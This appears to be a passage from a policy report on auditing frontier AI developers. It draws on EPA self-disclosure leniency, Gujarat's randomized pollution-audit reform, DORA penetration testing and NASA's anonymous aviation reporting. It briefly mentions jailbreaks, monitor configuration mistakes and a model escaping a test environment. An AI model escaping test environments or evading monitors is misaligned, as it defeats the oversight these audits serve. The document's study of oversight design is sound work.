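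Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had reported their own violations. The lighter scrutiny seems to have been justified, because companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. According to a strategy+business summary of an earlier version of the paper, only companies that already had good compliance records improved. An AI developer's willingness to report its flaws may similarly be a sign of its general conduct, but a regulator shouldn't expect a careless developer to improve just because it joins a reporting scheme.

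The Audit Policy supports leniency for flaws that a developer finds, reports and fixes, as long as someone else might otherwise find them. But its second condition requires that violations be found voluntarily. If an AI law copied that condition and also required red teaming, flaws found by the required tests would get no leniency, and developers would have a reason to keep those tests shallow. The EPA's exception for comprehensive environmental management systems suggests a solution. Companies can get credit for violations they find through such a system even if they set it up under a settlement, because the EPA feared that refusing credit would discourage them from agreeing to one. Leniency can also coexist with a duty to disclose, because the voluntary condition applies only to finding a violation, and companies can still get credit when another law obliges them to report it.

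Leniency didn't require secrecy either, since the EPA publishes the terms of each settlement, including the nature of the violation and the schedule for correcting it. The hardest part to apply to AI is the definition of a violation. A factory usually breaks a written limit that existed before the audit, whereas most AI laws set no limit on how often a safeguard may fail. A regulator would have to decide that having a jailbreak was an offence before it could offer a developer leniency for one.

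### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat provides the best evidence on auditors' independence. In 1996, its High Court created an audit scheme under which factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The system's rules included several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. Each four-member team had to include people with specified scientific degrees and get recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the factory still chose and paid its auditor.

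Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that this system mostly produced false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples would have cost roughly 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

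With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old rules and changed four things for the others:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
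- **Rechecks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds in advance.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked readings at factories under the old rules. The table gives the results. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

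| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the rechecks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the table shows that some auditors still made numbers up.

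Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, which makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors. This finding is the most relevant to AI because an evaluator's good character and technical skill may not be enough if the company it evaluates decides whether to hire it again.

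Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the reformed system. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, gives this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The economists' paper supports a narrower claim, because nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories also had a large influence on the result. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

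Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them. An AI audit law with negligible penalties should therefore be expected to change developers' behaviour little, even if the reports are accurate.

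Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the better pay and still invent the readings. Even with rechecks, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned.

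The reform also seems to have been worth its cost. The researchers estimate $1,300 in costs and $7,300 in benefits per factory, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL reports that from March 2015 software assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials could influence the match. The factories pay a fixed price for the audit. Who pays the auditor therefore seems to matter less than whether the company can choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

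Illinois's AI audit law leaves both decisions to the developer. It bans fees that depend on the result and financial interests between developer and auditor, which resembles the safeguards that existed on paper in Gujarat but failed. The comparison may be too harsh, because a frontier AI audit would be a public event and an auditor that wrote a worthless report would risk its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a concentrated market with few auditors, but add that recent US history suggests even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

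The recheck is the hardest part of these audits to copy in red teaming. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings. Red teams' results vary much more, so a second team's new finding doesn't show that the first team was lazy or dishonest. A regulator can repeat a scored evaluation or reproduce a reported flaw, but it can't easily recheck a claim to have found nothing.

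One way around this would be to test the auditors. The paper cites a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a hidden flaw planted in a test copy of the model and count how many auditors find it. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so this would measure the auditors' effort better than the real model's safety.

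### A compulsory attack with confidential results

The EU already compels some companies to undergo red teaming. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to commission "threat-led penetration testing". These tests target computer networks rather than AI models. Supervisors choose the firms, which include major banks, mainly for the damage their failure could do. Many European authorities had run similar tests since the European Central Bank published its TIBER-EU framework in 2018, and banks usually took part voluntarily.

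Article 26 of DORA requires a selected firm to run a test at least every three years, though its supervisor can ask for more or fewer. The testers attack the live systems behind critical functions such as payments, and the supervisor validates the scope. A specialist outside provider first studies who would plausibly attack the firm and how. The testers then imitate those attackers for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the staff who defend the network respond as they would to criminals. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together to work out what the defenders missed.

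The firm hires and pays the testers, who must meet standards of expertise and reputation and carry insurance. It may use its own staff, with the supervisor's approval, but must bring in outsiders for at least every third test. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use outsiders.

When the test ends, the firm gives its supervisor a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs and documents showing that it followed the rules. The supervisor then issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test as the law requires. The attestation lets authorities in other EU countries accept the test instead of ordering another. It doesn't certify that the firm is secure, so a bank whose testers took control of its payment system can receive the same attestation as one whose defenders stopped them on the first day. DORA doesn't require either bank to publish the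 findings.

This design addresses the main danger in the economic theory of disclosure, which is that firms avoid bad news by not testing. The bank has to test, and a bad result does it less harm because customers and rivals don't see it. The bank might still prefer a weak test, but the 12-week minimum, the rules on testers and the supervisor's control over scope make that harder to arrange. The Illinois act has none of these protections.

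There is little evidence of what these tests achieve, partly because the findings are secret and the legal duty is recent. The Bank of England, which started a similar scheme called CBEST in 2014, publishes anonymised summaries of the weaknesses its tests reveal, including basic failings such as poor control over who can access which systems. These summaries confirm that the attacks find real problems at firms that already spend heavily on security. They can't show whether testing reduces break-ins, because there is no untested group of banks for comparison.

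The arrangement also relies on a supervisor that can understand the findings and force the firm to act. Bank supervisors had long experience of licensing and inspecting banks before these tests began. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers of the most capable models, but the United States has no comparable supervisor for them. Without one, confidential results would go to an office that might not be able to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one, and nobody outside could notice the mistake.

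Secrecy between a firm and its supervisor is also less suitable for AI, because some attacks on agents work against many developers' models. Anonymised warnings like those the Bank of England publishes would help, but an AI supervisor would need to send them within days.

### Keeping the collector of reports apart from the enforcer

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

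In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots had little reason to trust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 with FAA funding.

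Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts read it, may call the reporter with questions, and then remove names and other identifying details. They send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act, and put many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

The reporter gets two protections. First, an FAA regulation bars the agency from using the report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The FAA can still pursue the violation if it learns of it in another way. Second, if it does so, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

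- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA may still record that the violation happened. The system does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

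NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that people trust the arrangement. But no experiment has tested this, and people report partly to protect themselves. A pilot who fears that a controller noticed a mistake has ten days to obtain protection by filing a report. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a hazard is, and NASA warns users of the database against using them that way.

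The aviation system lets the public read about the hazard while keeping the reporter anonymous, whereas in the bank tests the supervisor knows whose flaw it is and the public learns neither the name nor the flaw. The aviation arrangement is attractive for AI safety because other developers need to know about a failure much more than they need to know who admitted it. It would also protect individual engineers without giving their employer a veto over what others learn.

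In the United States, it would take some care to separate the body that collects incident reports from the one that enforces the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would both receive incident reports and be able to suspend models. CAISI is part of the same department, although its voluntary work with developers might make it seem a natural counterpart to NASA. Developers might not trust CAISI with a report unless a law barred the rest of the department from using that report against them.

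Anonymity is also much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A report about a misread altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report that a model with a particular tool escaped a particular kind of test environment might identify the company, and only a handful of its engineers may have known about the escape. NASA's method would work better for general lessons, such as a mistake in how a team configured its monitors, than for a detailed account of a single incident.

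### Few developers, few auditors and fast-changing models

The environmental schemes covered hundreds or thousands of sites, but the US has only about five frontier AI developers. If a regulator randomly chose two of the five for a new audit system and left the other three under the old one, there would be ten possible pairs. The chosen two would therefore do better than all the others one time in ten even if the new system had no effect. No experiment on five companies could be as conclusive as Gujarat's, so lawmakers will have to judge AI audits mostly by looking closely at individual cases.

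With so few AI developers, a regulator should also adjust some of the numbers it takes from other industries. Rechecking 20% of audits makes sense for hundreds of factories. Among five developers, it would mean about one recheck a year, and each developer would have a 51% chance of avoiding any recheck for three years. Rechecking every audit would be affordable and would make it much harder for a developer to count on a flawed audit going unnoticed.

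The shortage of auditors is more serious. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served the 473 factories, and more firms applied for the reformed scheme than it could use. An AI regulator couldn't count on such competition. Charnock and colleagues found only two completed embedded assessments of frontier developers by the autumn of 2026: METR's three-week review at Anthropic and the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Hugging Face investigators had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the model involved. They had so much material that they had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

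METR has since taken on longer work at both companies. If a regulator picked auditors at random from a few organisations, it would often get one that already had a relationship with the developer or lacked the right expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments last longer than a year in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A long random assignment would preserve most of the auditor's independence without wasting that knowledge.

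Brundage and colleagues propose to expand the supply of auditors through a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, and by letting organisations form consortia when none has all the skills required. This would take time, and a law that demanded many audits before there were auditors to do them would probably repeat what happened in Gujarat, where auditors sold reports for less than the cost of doing the work.

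Models also change much faster than factories or banks. Auditors in Gujarat sent in their reports by mid-February of the year after their visits, when the boilers they had measured were usually still in place. A bank's attestation may have to last three years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. An annual audit could describe models that the developer had already replaced, and a recheck ten days after the first test might examine a different version. Developers would need to keep an unaltered copy of each audited model and its safeguards for the team doing the recheck.

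Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that a conclusion lapse automatically when any of its assumptions stops being true. Auditors could examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, while a major release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated checks would watch for smaller changes in between. This would suit AI better than the three-year cycle for banks, but it would take far more of auditors' already scarce time.
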